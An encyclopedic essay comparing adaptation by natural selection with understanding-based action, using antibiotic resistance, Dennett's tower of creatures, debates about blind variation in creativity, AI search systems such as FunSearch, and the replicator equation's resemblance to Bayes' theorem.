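# Adaptation by natural selection and action based on understanding

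## What does it mean to adapt without understanding?

Adaptation is the process by which living things come to fit their surroundings. It can happen by natural selection, in which badly suited variants leave fewer offspring than well-suited ones and so become rarer. No member of the population needs to understand this process. Adaptation can also happen when an individual finds out how its surroundings work and acts on that knowledge. Philosophers, biologists, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how different these processes are, and about whether selection alone can enable living things to exploit an environment as fully as understanding can.

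The history of vancomycin, an antibiotic that doctors hold in reserve for infections that resist other drugs, contains examples of both adaptation by natural selection and action based on understanding. Vancomycin binds to a bacterium's unfinished cell wall, where a chain of building blocks ends in two units of the amino acid alanine, and keeps the wall from linking up. Some bacteria now make chains that end in lactate instead, which replaces a nitrogen atom and its hydrogen with an oxygen atom. The drug loses one hydrogen bond and binds about a thousand times more weakly, according to *Iterative Chemical Engineering of Vancomycin Leads to Novel Vancomycin Analogs*. Doctors had used vancomycin for some thirty years before resistant enterococci, a group of gut bacteria, began to appear in the late 1980s. Resistant MRSA, a staphylococcus that already withstood methicillin, followed in 2002,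 according to CIDRAP's *Scientists create a more potent, durable version of vancomycin* (2017).

Unlike the bacteria, the chemist Dale Boger and his colleagues worked out how this resistance operates, and they used that knowledge to change the drug at the same weak spot. They knew which contact the drug had lost. They also knew that resistant bacteria go on making the ordinary ending alongside the altered one, so a useful drug would have to bind both. One of their answers was to replace a single oxygen atom in vancomycin with a nitrogen carrying a hydrogen. In laboratory tests, the core of the drug with that one change bound the altered ending about 600 times more strongly than the unchanged core did, and bound the ordinary ending about half as well as before. By 2017 Boger's group had been altering vancomycin for nearly 20 years, CIDRAP reported, and the newest version still needed tests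 in people, as Piazza noted that year for the US National Institutes of Health.

Bacteria can evolve resistance to an antibiotic fast enough to film. In *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance*, Gross, Yelin and colleagues (2024) put *E. coli* on a giant plate of growth medium laid out in bands, with five times as much of the antibiotic ampicillin at each step. The weakest dose was twice what stops the ancestral strain from growing. The bacteria spread until they reached a band in which they could not grow, and stayed there until a mutant appeared that could. Its descendants then filled the new band. Within nine days some lineages had reached the strongest dose, and the most resistant samples withstood more than 400 times as much ampicillin as their ancestor. All of the most resistant samples carried more than 20 copies of the gene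 for an enzyme that breaks ampicillin down. When the experimenters deleted that gene and started again, the bacteria evolved nearly as much resistance through combinations of mutations in genes for pumps, pores and the control of other genes.

### The basic terms

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when heritable variants reproduce at different rates. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives three conditions for it, which Thomas Nagel quotes in a 2017 essay in The New York Review of Books: the members of the population vary, the variation causes them to reproduce at different rates, and offspring inherit it. The plate met all three. Cells differed in how much ampicillin they could tolerate, the more tolerant ones left more descendants in the next band, and those descendants inherited their mutations. A variant's fitness is its expected reproductive success in a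 given environment, so a mutation that raises fitness in a band with ampicillin may have no effect on it, or lower it, where there is none.

The variation is blind: new variants arise regardless of whether they will help. Adaptation therefore depends heavily on population size. Gross and colleagues also grew the same strain in three different volumes of culture. In the two smaller volumes, resistance stalled at about ten times the ancestral level after six days, while in 8 millilitres it climbed to about 250 times that level, most likely because the small populations never produced the rarer mutations they would have needed.

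An agent is anything that senses its situation and acts in pursuit of a goal, and a learning agent changes how it acts based on its own experience. According to the computer scientist Pei Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence*, intelligence consists, roughly, of changes that depend on experience and take place within an individual, while evolution consists of changes that do not depend on experience and take place within a species. Both processes change a policy, a rule that determines which action an agent takes in each situation. Under this definition, the rule could be in the genes, in a habit, or in the conclusions of someone who has thought the matter through.

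Some agents also have an internal model, a state that carries information about how the environment responds to actions and that the agent can use to predict those responses. Understanding-based action is action that an agent chooses because its model predicts that the action will serve its goal. Boger, for example, could ask how changing an atom would affect the fit between drug and cell wall before anyone had made the compound. This definition of understanding does not require consciousness or language. Philosophers who want more from the word will find it too broad, but it has the advantage that researchers can look for understanding in animals such as rats.

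How well a population or an agent has adapted depends on its exploitation, which is how much food, reproduction or reward it obtains from its environment compared with the most it could obtain. Learning theorists measure how much less reward a policy obtains than the best possible policy would, and call this difference regret.

The contrast between bacteria and chemists can be overdrawn. Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, argues that a good deal of human design also comes from variation and selection, with little foresight. For violins, he cites measurements of 470 instruments showing that the sound-holes changed gradually over several centuries from round openings to the f-shape, as one would expect if makers copied each other imperfectly and louder instruments were favored. This account may well be right about violins, but it fits the single-atom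 change in vancomycin less well, because the chemists had identified the lost contact and set out to restore it. Still, nearly 20 years of successive alterations suggest that there was plenty of trial and error too.

### Competence without comprehension

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett called what the bacteria have "competence without comprehension". In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, a 2012 magazine essay, he credited the idea to both Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. Darwin showed that a process with no understanding can produce well-designed organisms, and Turing showed that a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett's favourite illustration was the Australian cathedral termite, which builds elaborate mounds that regulate the temperature and gases of the colony below. There is a good reason for the mound's shape, but no termite has that reason. Tufts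 Now's *Why Are There Minds* (2017) quotes him as saying that there is "no architect termite". Dennett called such reasons free-floating. He thought that much of what people do also rests on them, including digestion and grasping doorknobs. Nagel, who rejects Dennett's account of consciousness, finds much of this insightful. Dennett held that comprehension is real and makes a difference, and that it grows by degrees out of accumulated competences, with no line above which the true kind begins. But he thought it rarer than people suppose, and his *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018) calls it "almost always optional, not necessary".

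### Where a behaviour came from and what it runs on

Calling a behaviour "evolved" or "learned" describes how the animal came by it, not what goes on inside the animal when it behaves. Inborn and learned behaviour can each be mechanical or involve some insight. People arguing about instinct and intelligence often confuse the two questions, as if inborn behaviour must be mechanical and learned behaviour must involve some insight.

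| | Runs on a fixed response | Runs on an internal model |
|---|---|---|
| **Inherited, through selection** | A reflex: a person blinks when something flies at the eye | A navigation system: a desert ant keeps track of its distance and direction from the nest, then runs straight home |
| **Learned, within one lifetime** | A habit: a cat presses the bar that has let it out of the box before | A map: a predator knows where the hunting grounds lie, and finds another way round when a flood cuts off the usual path |

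The cat belonged to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who shut cats in puzzle boxes and gave them fish when they got out by pressing a bar or sliding a latch. As Wasserman describes it, their escape times fell over repeated trials. Thorndike concluded that success had made the cats more likely to repeat the movement that came before it, without any sudden insight into the latch. Researchers now call this model-free learning, in which an animal learns which actions have worked without learning why. The predator in the table shows model-based learning, because it has learned what its actions lead to and chooses by comparing the results it predicts.

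The ant inherits the machinery for working out where it is, but must use it afresh on every trip, a combination that people tend to forget. The running tally in its head is a very small model, which predicts where a run in a given direction will end. This is not a reflex, because the right direction home differs from one trip to the next.

Real cases do not always fit clearly into one category. A rat that falls ill once after eating something with a distinctive smell may avoid that smell from then on. The rat has learned something about its world, but only because it inherited a readiness to connect smells with sickness. Dennett thinks the rat has "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model", and points out that an experimenter can easily trick it because it relies only on the smell.

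Confusing the question of how a behaviour originated with the question of what produces it also causes trouble for definitions of intelligence. Wang and others have defined intelligence as a capacity to adapt to the environment. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that this definition would include bacteria, and that bird migration is a successful adaptation yet partly pre-programmed. Wang can reply that his definition concerns change that depends on an individual's experience, which rules out the bacteria on the plate. But this reply addresses only the behaviour's origin. Thorndike's cats changed through experience, and they may have had no model of the latch. Watching the finished behaviour doesn't settle what produces it either, because very simple processes can produce sophisticated-looking behaviour in the right setting, as Clatterbuck (2018) stresses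 in *Dennett’s Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*.

### Wet years and dry years

These distinctions are easier to keep apart in a made-up case. In one valley, every year is either wet or dry. In a wet year the river floods the low ground, and only birds that nest on the hillside raise any young. In a dry year the hillside has almost no food, and birds that nest by the river do well. Each bird has to choose one place to nest before the year turns out wet or dry.

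Suppose the birds inherit their choice of nesting site. After a run of wet years, most of the population will nest on the hillside, because their parents and grandparents were the ones that bred. None of them knows anything about floods. A dry year then raises the share of river nesters again. A long-lived bird that could learn might instead return to wherever it last had a full nest. That is a habit like the cat's, and it works as long as this year resembles the last.

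If deep spring snow on the mountains always comes before a wet year, birds can use it to choose where to nest. A bird with a model of the valley, in which melting snow raises the river and floods low nests, can move up the hill in a snowy spring even if it has never lost a nest. But a lineage could also acquire an inborn rule, "nest on the hillside if the mountains are white", simply because birds with that rule left more young. Someone who watched the two birds for twenty years would see them make the same choice every time.

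The two birds may behave differently once people build a dam upstream. Snow no longer brings floods, and the low ground is now the better place even in a wet year. The bird with the inborn rule still climbs the hill every snowy spring. The other bird may stay by the river, but only if it has noticed the dam and its model includes the route by which snow becomes floodwater, which would be difficult for a bird. If the spring offers no clue about flooding, a model can give only the odds, and even a bird that knew them exactly would have to gamble. A long-lived bird that loses the gamble can breed again another year. But if adults live for only one breeding season, a lineage ends the first year that none of its members raises young, however good the earlier years were.

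### What "equally well" could mean

Whether selection can match understanding in exploiting the valley depends on what we compare. If we compare only the final behaviour, the snow rule shows that selection sometimes can, given a steady environment, enough time and a variant with the right rule.

It is harder to say whether selection can reach every behaviour that a reasoning agent can. Each intermediate form of a complicated adaptation has to survive and reproduce, whereas a chemist can sketch ten useless compounds before finding a useful one. Vancomycin resistance is a reason for caution about concluding that selection is therefore more limited. *Hydrogen Bonding (Base Pairing) in Antiviral Activity* explains that this resistance takes several enzymes: one makes lactate, another joins it to alanine, and a third breaks up the ordinary alanine pairs. Bacteria have the whole set, though it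 is not obvious how any one of these enzymes would have helped against the drug by itself.

Whether adaptation or understanding works faster depends on what one counts. The bacteria on the plate took nine days and Boger's laboratory took nearly 20 years, but the problems were not equally hard, and resistance to vancomycin itself took decades to appear in hospitals. Bacteria also divide quickly and in enormous numbers, and most of the cells that met a new dose of ampicillin got no further. A slow-breeding animal could not adapt this way because it could not replace such losses.

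The remaining comparison is how each performs after a change, in situations that played no part in the selection or the learning. Researchers call success in such situations generalisation. According to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, neither side always does better. Where the environment stays the same or changes predictably, Wang expects a fixed system to be more stable and efficient, because flexibility can only make things worse. Where it changes unpredictably, the fixed system's knowledge goes out of date, and a learner has some chance if the changes are not too fast or drastic. The learner can still fail, because its predictions also come from the past. In the first snowy spring after the dam, even the bird with the model has only seen snow followed by floods.

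## How does a population's search differ from a search inside a model?

Natural selection and planning both work through many possibilities and keep a few. On the ampicillin plate, each possibility was a living cell. A mutation arose in one bacterium, and the drug either stopped that bacterium or let it divide. A bacterium with a bad mutation suffered its full effects. The DNA of the cells that divided remained in the population, but no record of the failed mutations did, so the same useless mutation could arise and fail repeatedly.

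A person deciding where to put a piano can go through a similar cycle without moving anything. In this example from Gary Cziko's *Without Miracles*, which argues that all knowledge comes from variation and selection, the person pictures the sofa under the window and the piano against the back wall, realises that the piano would block the bookcase, and drops the plan. The person tests each imagined arrangement against what they know of the room, so rejecting a bad one takes only a few seconds. Knowing that the bookcase needs clear space also rules out every other arrangement that would block it, including ones the person has not yet pictured. But if the person remembers the wall as wider than it is, they will not discover the mistake until the movers arrive.

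A test in the world often gives little information about what went wrong. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares it to running a business when the only feedback is whether the business goes bankrupt. The owner makes billions of decisions, directly or through employees, and one bankruptcy cannot show which of them was to blame. With a great many companies, good decisions would gradually become more common among the survivors, but only if new companies copied the old ones accurately. Branwen thinks companies copy so badly that they hardly evolve. Bacteria copy themselves very well, but the problem of blame remains: a helpful mutation can disappear because it arose in a cell that also carried a harmful one.

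Such a crude test has the advantage of measuring what matters. A forecast of profits can be wrong in the same direction year after year, but a bankrupt company has actually run out of money. Branwen therefore sees many systems as having two layers, in which a slow and wasteful outer process keeps a fast but fallible inner one in check. Humans, for example, plan with brains that evolved, and lineages that planned badly enough died out.

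### Weighing rocks

A simple task shows how much work it takes to build a model and when that work is worthwhile. Someone has 100 rocks, a reference weight, and a balance that shows which of two objects is heavier. They must find the heaviest rock that does not outweigh the reference. One way is to compare each rock with the reference, discard it if it is heavier, and otherwise compare it with the best rock so far. This takes at most 199 comparisons. Writers on optimisation call this method search in the territory, because the searcher handles the actual rocks.

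To search in the map, the person first weighs every rock in grams and enters the weights in a spreadsheet. The person can then follow the same procedure with these figures, discarding those that are too high and keeping the best of the others. The two searches can therefore use the same algorithm and differ only in whether it works on the rocks or on their recorded weights. Searching the map needs one extra step, because somebody still has to find the right rock in the pile.

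The spreadsheet is worth making if more questions will follow. It can be ready before anyone chooses a reference weight, and people can also use it to find the lightest rock, or a set of rocks that together weigh ten kilos.

Someone with only the balance could also prepare by ranking the rocks. Comparing every pair would take 4,950 weighings, but most are unnecessary because if A outweighs B and B outweighs C, then A outweighs C. An efficient sorting method ranks 100 rocks in at most 573 comparisons. After that, a new reference weight takes at most seven, because each comparison halves the part of the ranking that could contain the answer. At worst, ranking first takes fewer comparisons in total by the third reference weight, 594 rather than the 597 needed without a ranking.

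Using a map also adds sources of error. The scale may drift, someone may mistype a weight, or a label may fall off a rock. Searching the territory requires only a working balance. A map is also limited to what its maker thought to record, so a list of weights can't help someone find the prettiest rock.

Natural selection searches by testing real organisms in the world rather than in a model of it. When a population of bacteria meets a new drug, it has to search again with live cells, although mutations that spread under earlier drugs may give it a head start. The boundary between the world and a model isn't perfectly sharp. For example, if someone lines up rocks on the ground in order of weight, the row is both a record of their weights and the rocks themselves.

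### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* draws a related distinction. A selection process can try an option, find out how good it is and move on to another, and only the final choice matters. For example, a computer program might try one set of numbers after another and output the best it has found. A control process gets only one run. A heat-seeking missile, for instance, cannot go back and try a different path, and each turn affects which turns it can make later.

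This distinction is separate from the one between territory and map. Natural selection tries many options in the world. A thermostat also acts in the world, but it corrects the temperature without trying alternatives. A chess program is a controller with a selection process inside it. It plays each game only once, so every move counts, but before moving it tries many moves in a model of the board. Demski thinks the best known way to make a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. However, the search finds whatever looks good in the model, and the model may be wrong.

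An agent can also use a model without searching it. A missile could track where its target is heading and calculate its next turn from a formula, without comparing alternatives. The desert ant's run home looks similar, since its running tally already gives the direction. In *Deconstructing the Law of Effect*, Gallistel raises the possibility that foraging animals follow the same policy throughout and feed it new information about where the food is. Their behaviour could then change as suddenly as the food supply does, without trial and error over policies.

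Demski tried several ways of making the line between selection and control precise and found problems with each. One was to define selection as a process that can measure exactly how good an option is, but many search programs get only noisy scores, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Another was to ask whether a choice affects later choices. This is hard to apply to a gambler with several slot machines whose odds are unknown. Pulling one lever leaves all the machines unchanged, but the gambler can't treat the pull as mere research because it costs money. Demski's preferred test was whether only the end result counts, but natural selection, the best-known selection process, fails it. He said he was still somewhat confused and suggested that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a process.

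A population has to stay alive while it searches by natural selection. A programmer can let a program produce bad results for a million rounds if the last round is good. A population of birds can't do this, because a single year of wrong choices could end the lineage.

### Dennett's ladder

Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, arranged several kinds of search in what he called the Tower of Generate-and-Test. Darwinian creatures are on the ground floor. Their designs vary blindly and survive or die. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, can also change during their lives by trying one action after another and repeating what brings a reward, as Thorndike's cats did. This flexibility helps them only because evolution also gave them rewards that happen to favour useful actions. Dennett remarks that the method is fine "so long as you are not killed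 by one of your early errors".

Popperian creatures test actions in thought before they perform them. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this ability lets our hypotheses die in our stead. According to Dennett, the testing is done by an "inner environment" that usually favours the actions the real world would favour, which it can do only if it contains a lot of information about the real world. It need not be a replica, so it can represent a stove burning a finger without anything in the head being burned.

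Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, are at the top of Dennett's hierarchy. Their inner environments draw on things that others have designed. A pair of scissors makes people more capable even if they could never have invented scissors, and Dennett thinks words do the same for thought.

Dennett later emphasised that all four creatures are caricatures. Real animals fall between them, and some may associate options with good or bad feelings, so they avoid certain actions without working out what would happen. He thinks people do this too, for instance when a scholar rejects any theory that "smacks of teleology" (explanation by purposes) without examining it.

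The philosopher Godfrey-Smith, whose conditions for natural selection appeared earlier, has two main objections to the tower. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (2018), he first argues that the tower leaves out a kind of learning that involves no trial and error. Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell came before food without having to try anything, and they could have learned this without being able to tell a good result from a bad one. Godfrey-Smith calls animals that can learn in this way Humean creatures, after the philosopher David Hume, who thought that ideas which occur together come to prompt each other.

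In the simplest version, suppose that nerve cell A can make cell C fire, while cell B has only a weak connection to C. If A and B often fire together, the connection from B to C grows stronger, until B can make C fire by itself. This happens without the animal generating or discarding any variants.

Learning by association may well have come first. Researchers have found it in most major groups of animals with a left and a right side, including a nematode worm with 302 neurons. A 2013 survey that Godfrey-Smith uses reports learning from reward in bees, crabs and crickets, but not in spiders or wasps, which can still learn by association. He is careful about this evidence, because experimenters may have used the wrong test or not published their failures. Some specialists also doubt that experiments can separate the two kinds of learning cleanly. But if the pattern is real, the first kind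 of learning to evolve was not itself a form of selection, though Dennett could fairly reply that natural selection still produced it.

Godfrey-Smith thinks the tower turns into a network above the Skinnerian level, because abilities appear in different combinations. Bees can learn to choose the larger of two objects and apply the rule to a new pair. They can also navigate by something like a map, and they show a form of imitation. They may do all this without much grasp of causes. An animal that sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall might learn to look for fruit on windy days. Realising that it could shake the branch itself takes a different ability.

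Imitation also changes which individuals suffer the effects of failed trials. Godfrey-Smith describes a model by Alan Rogers in which copiers enter a population of trial-and-error learners. The copiers do well at first because they get the right behaviour without making the mistakes themselves. As they become more common, more of them copy other copiers, and when the environment changes they go on copying behaviour that no longer works. The population settles at a mixture of copiers and learners, with the same average fitness as when everyone learned by trial and error.

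Godfrey-Smith's other objection is that Dennett sometimes counts as Popperian any animal that uses information to filter which actions it tries, including fish. Godfrey-Smith points out that even Pavlovian learning could provide such a filter. To generate and test actions in its head, an animal has to assess their consequences. People can do this, and possibly some mammals and birds can too. This stricter standard seems better, because a rat that feels disgust at a smell has narrowed its options without predicting anything.

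### What makes selection blind

A population can meet Godfrey-Smith's three conditions for natural selection whatever the source of its variants. Suppose that researchers work out which gene would protect a bacterium from a drug, insert the gene into one cell in a thousand, and add the drug. The cells vary, the variation makes them reproduce at different rates, and their offspring inherit it. The population will change by natural selection, even though the researchers designed the successful variant. Biologists therefore have to study how mutations arise to determine whether variation is blind.

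Kronfeldner (2009) explains in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited* that biologists call mutations blind even when some are more likely than others. Suppose that version A of a gene mutates into version B once in a million copies, while B mutates back into A once in ten million. Mutation then favours B by ten to one, but it is still blind unless it favours B because B is fitter. Ultraviolet light can likewise raise the mutation rate without making useful mutations more likely than others.

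An organism's past also limits which variants are possible. For example, a lineage that has evolved a half-wing is very unlikely to produce an arm instead. Kronfeldner treats these limits as compatible with blind variation, because they come from earlier selection. Variation would be directed only if the present environment made the useful variants more likely to arise.

In the extreme case of directed variation, which Kronfeldner associates with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the environment produces exactly the changes that organisms need, so selection plays no role. But if useful variants are only somewhat more likely than chance would make them, selection is still needed. Darwin himself relied partly on directed variation. A process can therefore be Darwinian in a broad sense without being blind, although the standard modern theory holds that mutations are blind.

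### Is thinking a blind search too?

The poet Paul Valéry wrote that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and one to choose among them. As Dennett explains in *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away*, Valéry meant two sides of a single inventor. The psychologist Donald Campbell went much further in 1960, claiming that every real gain in knowledge depends on blind variation and selective retention, whether in a species, an animal or a scientist. Popper held a similar view, and Cziko later defended Campbell's version at length.

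Campbell argued that people do not seem to think blindly because they use shortcuts, which replace slower and more dangerous kinds of trial and error. Cziko illustrates this with a blind man trying to get out of a strange house. Using only his hands, he bumps into furniture and may fall down the stairs. A cane lets him hit obstacles with its tip instead of his body. A device that turns distance into the pitch of a tone would let him explore the room from where he stands. Each aid makes his errors quicker and less dangerous, but he still does not know beforehand where the door is. Campbell thought that eyesight, memory and imagination are further aids of this kind, and he arranged eleven such levels in a hierarchy that starts with genes.

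Critics object that human ideas are guided from the start. For example, a mechanic working on a car that won't start doesn't examine the muffler. In Kronfeldner's terms, having a problem in mind makes people more likely to come up with useful ideas. Boger's group had a problem in mind when it chose which atom of vancomycin to change.

Cziko's *Without Miracles* contains three replies. The first is that the mechanic's knowledge must itself have come from earlier trial and error. The second is that knowledge narrows a search without finishing it, so the last step into the unknown is still a guess. The third is that guidance can mislead. Astronomers made good use of the idea that the earth was at the centre of the universe, but Copernicus had to abandon it. Evolution also builds on the results of earlier selection. Stein and Lipton's *Where guesses come from* (1989) compares the rules of thumb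 that guide guesses to preadaptations, which are features that evolved for one purpose and later became useful for another.

Earlier trial and error explains where the guidance came from, but it does not show that guided ideas are blind. As with instinct and learning, the argument confuses where an ability came from with how it works. Even if Boger's colleagues owed all their chemistry to generations of failed experiments, they chose that atom because of the problem they were trying to solve, which is what Kronfeldner means by directed variation. The point about the last step is harder to dismiss, since they still had to test each change to find out whether it worked.

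Campbell later proposed replacing "blind" with "unjustified", meaning that the person who has an idea does not yet know whether it is good. Kronfeldner points out that this is a much weaker requirement. A mechanic's first guess about a dead engine is directed because the symptoms prompted it, but it is still unjustified because it may be wrong. The biologists' definition makes thinking sighted if usefulness has any influence on which ideas occur, while Campbell's later definition makes it blind unless the thinker is certain. Kronfeldner concludes that the two sides mostly agree about how people think and disagree about whether to call it blind.

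The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who has defended Campbell's theory since the 1980s, has tried to make it exact. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, describes an idea with three numbers between 0 and 1. The number p is how likely the person was to think of it straight away, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. The idea's creativity, c, and its sightedness, s, are then:

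c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

s = p × u × v

An unlikely and useful idea that began as a hunch might have p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5, which gives a creativity of about 0.4. A solution to a quadratic equation found with the standard formula has a value of 1 for all three, so it is perfectly sighted and not creative. Simonton measures blindness by v alone, and an idea is blinder the closer v is to 0. If v is 1, creativity is always 0, so every creative idea must be at least partly blind.

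This result follows from including surprise in the definition of creativity, and Simonton admits that it can look like a tautology. It cannot settle how people come up with ideas. In his own example, James Watson was working out how the four bases of DNA fit together and, according to Simonton, knew that one of four possible combinations had to be right. Each combination therefore has a v of about 0.25, which makes it mostly blind. But v measures Watson's uncertainty about which of the four was correct. It leaves out his extensive knowledge of the molecule, which had already excluded every other possibility.

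Simonton also withdraws his earlier claims that the theory is Darwinian and that blind variation is random. Campbell's 1960 article did not require randomness or cite Darwin. A search can be systematic and still blind, as when someone who has lost their keys searches the house square by square.

Asking how blind a search is may be more useful than asking whether it is blind. In *Mechanisms of Change and Creativity in Nature and Culture*, Dietrich (2025) places processes of change on a scale of sightedness, with biological evolution at the blind end. Learning is at the sighted end because a learner can compare each attempt with a target and correct the error. Creative thinking is in between because nobody knows the solution to a new problem in advance, but the brain predicts where it might lie and tries ideas in that direction.

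Not all learning seems to be guided by information about which way to adjust. An archer who sees an arrow land too far left has that information, but Thorndike's cats in the puzzle box found out only whether the door had opened, which is closer to the feedback that a bacterium's descendants get.

### Searches that combine the two

Computer scientists have built searches with varying amounts of guidance. A genetic algorithm makes random changes to a set of candidate solutions, tests them and copies the best. Simonton takes the success of such programs as evidence that a search can start from ignorance and still solve real problems. Estimation-of-distribution algorithms build a statistical model of which candidates have scored well and use it to choose what to test next. Demski notes that when each test takes substantial resources, it may even be worth planning which tests will reveal most,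 which means searching a model of the search itself.

Language models can guide the variation too. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, worked on a puzzle about choosing as many points as possible, with no three in a line, from a grid in which every coordinate can take three values. FunSearch kept a collection of short computer programs that built such sets. It gave a language model some of the programs that had scored well and had it write a new one. It then ran the new program, discarded it if it failed or broke the rule, and otherwise stored it with its score. In eight dimensions, where the grid has 6,561 points, one of the resulting programs built a set of 512 points, 16 more than the largest previously known set.

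FunSearch's language model had learned from a vast amount of human code, and it wrote each new program after seeing successful earlier ones, so its changes were much more likely to help than random edits. The variation was therefore not blind in the biologists' sense. Yet most of its programs did not improve on the earlier ones, and the only way to find those that did was to run them. The same company's AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the method to longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires.

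The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies this kind of search to the program that makes the proposals. It is named after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier proposal for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. The newer system's designers thought such proofs impractical and replaced them with tests. A coding program uses a language model to revise its own code, and each new version attempts a set of real software problems. Over repeated rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50%. The system also keeps an archive of working versions, including some that scored worse than their parents, because a poor version sometimes has a very good descendant. A wild population has no such archive, so variants carried by only one lineage are lost when that lineage dies out.

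## Does natural selection itself learn or understand anything?

A wild population has no record of the variants that have arisen in it, but its mix of variants changes with its surroundings. One might say that the population on the plate learned something about ampicillin as mutations that protected against it spread. Some researchers mean this almost literally, because the standard equation for natural selection has the same form as Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs given new evidence.

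### Selection and Bayes' theorem

Suppose that type i makes up a share xᵢ of a population. Its fitness is fᵢ, in descendants per member, and the average fitness of the whole population is f̄. The replicator equation gives the type's share in the next generation:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ × fᵢ / f̄

Bayes' theorem applies to someone who is choosing among hypotheses and observes some evidence, E. The person multiplies the earlier probability of each hypothesis by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then divides by how likely the evidence was overall:

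P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E)

| Natural selection | Bayes' theorem |
|---|---|
| Share of a type before selection, xᵢ | Probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, P(Hᵢ) |
| Fitness of the type, fᵢ | Probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, P(E \| Hᵢ) |
| Average fitness, f̄ | Overall probability of the evidence, P(E) |
| Share of the type after selection, xᵢ′ | Probability of the hypothesis after the evidence, P(Hᵢ \| E) |

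If a type makes up a tenth of a population and has a fitness of 3, while its rival has a fitness of 1, the average fitness is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. The type's share therefore rises to 0.1 × 3 / 1.2 = 0.25 in the next generation, then to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 over the following three.

Suppose someone draws balls from a bag, putting each one back. They think there is a 0.1 probability that three quarters of the balls are red and a 0.9 probability that only a quarter are. A red ball is three times as likely if the bag is mostly red, so the first one raises the probability that it is from 0.1 to 0.25. Three more red balls raise it to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A blue ball would cancel the effect of one red ball, just as a generation in which the rival did three times better would return the type to its previous share.

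The mix of types in a population reflects how well each type has done so far, much as a Bayesian's probabilities reflect how well each hypothesis has predicted the evidence. Births and deaths multiply each type's share by its relative success, so nobody has to calculate the update. But selection cannot add a type that no member of the population carries, however useful it would be, just as evidence cannot raise a hypothesis's probability from zero.

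### Which way the comparison runs

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of two people who independently found this correspondence, does not conclude from it that evolution is a kind of reasoning. In *Bayes < Darwin-Wallace* (2009), he calls Bayes' theorem "a very limited special case" of the replicator equation, which makes Bayesian updating a simple kind of selection. He adds that the equation covers only half of Darwin's idea, keeping what works, and leaves out where new variants come from. Certain kinds of learning by reward also lead to the replicator equation, so by the same argument Bayesian updating resembles forming a habit.

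Harper (2010), the other discoverer, agrees in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* that the replicator equation is more general than Bayes' theorem, because a type's fitness can depend on the rest of the population. For example, a bird that eats an unusual food may do well only while few others eat it. But in Bayes' theorem, how well a hypothesis predicts red balls doesn't depend on how many people believe it.

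Harper also proves that if a population changes continuously and settles at a stable mix of types, selection near that mix steadily reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the current proportions are from the stable ones. Statisticians use the same divergence to measure how much a learner gains from evidence. However, selection can hold several types at a stable mix only if their fitnesses depend on the mix, the case that Bayes' theorem leaves out.

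The shared form is also very common. If a tenth of someone's savings is in a fund that triples in value each year and the rest is in cash, the fund's share will also rise to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.9. Nobody would say the savings had learned which investment was better. The owner might have learned this, but only by looking at the accounts.

Shalizi's comparison has still been useful in mathematics. In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), he studies what happens when every hypothesis under consideration is wrong. Under certain conditions, probability concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, much as selection favours the fittest types available even if none is well adapted. He first found these results by thinking of hypotheses as competing replicators.

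If selection is a learning method, it is a slow one. *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm* (Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues, 2023) compared it with a Bayesian program at identifying the fitter of two types. At each step in the simulated population, one individual reproduced, with fitter individuals more likely to do so, and its offspring replaced another individual chosen at random. A type's share of the population was treated as the level of confidence that this type was the fitter one. The Bayesian program used data from the same kind of births and deaths, but before each step it could choose the most informative mix of types. Its confidence could build up several times faster, though it also fluctuated more.

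The population was slower partly because it was benefiting from the fitter type while still gathering information about it. As that type spread, the population moved away from the mix at which each birth and death would have been most informative. The gambler with the slot machines faced the same trade-off. The program lost nothing by resetting its numbers before each birth, which no real population could do.

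### Adding mutation

Real populations also mutate, and mutation breaks the match with Bayes' theorem. Suppose one in ten offspring of each type turns into the other type. Selection raises the fitter type's share from 0.1 to 0.25, as before. Mutation then removes a tenth of that share and adds a tenth of the other type's 0.75, which makes 0.3. Over many generations, the share levels off at about 0.86, whereas someone who drew only red balls would approach certainty.

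Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, found that selection with mutation has the same form as prediction in a hidden Markov model, which statisticians use to follow something they can't see as it changes. A coastguard tracking a boat in fog could use such a model. Each radio signal makes some positions more likely than others. Between signals the boat may move, so the coastguard spreads the probability of each position over the positions nearby. Selection corresponds to the radio signal and mutation to the spreading.

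Akyıldız argues that, on this view, evolution is more like tracking than learning. A system that tracks a moving boat usually forgets old signals quickly, because they reveal little about where the boat is now. In *Bayes and Darwin*, Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues (2022) give more weight to the same family of equations, and hold that the mix of types in a population can record the regularities of a changing environment in the way that best predicts what comes next.

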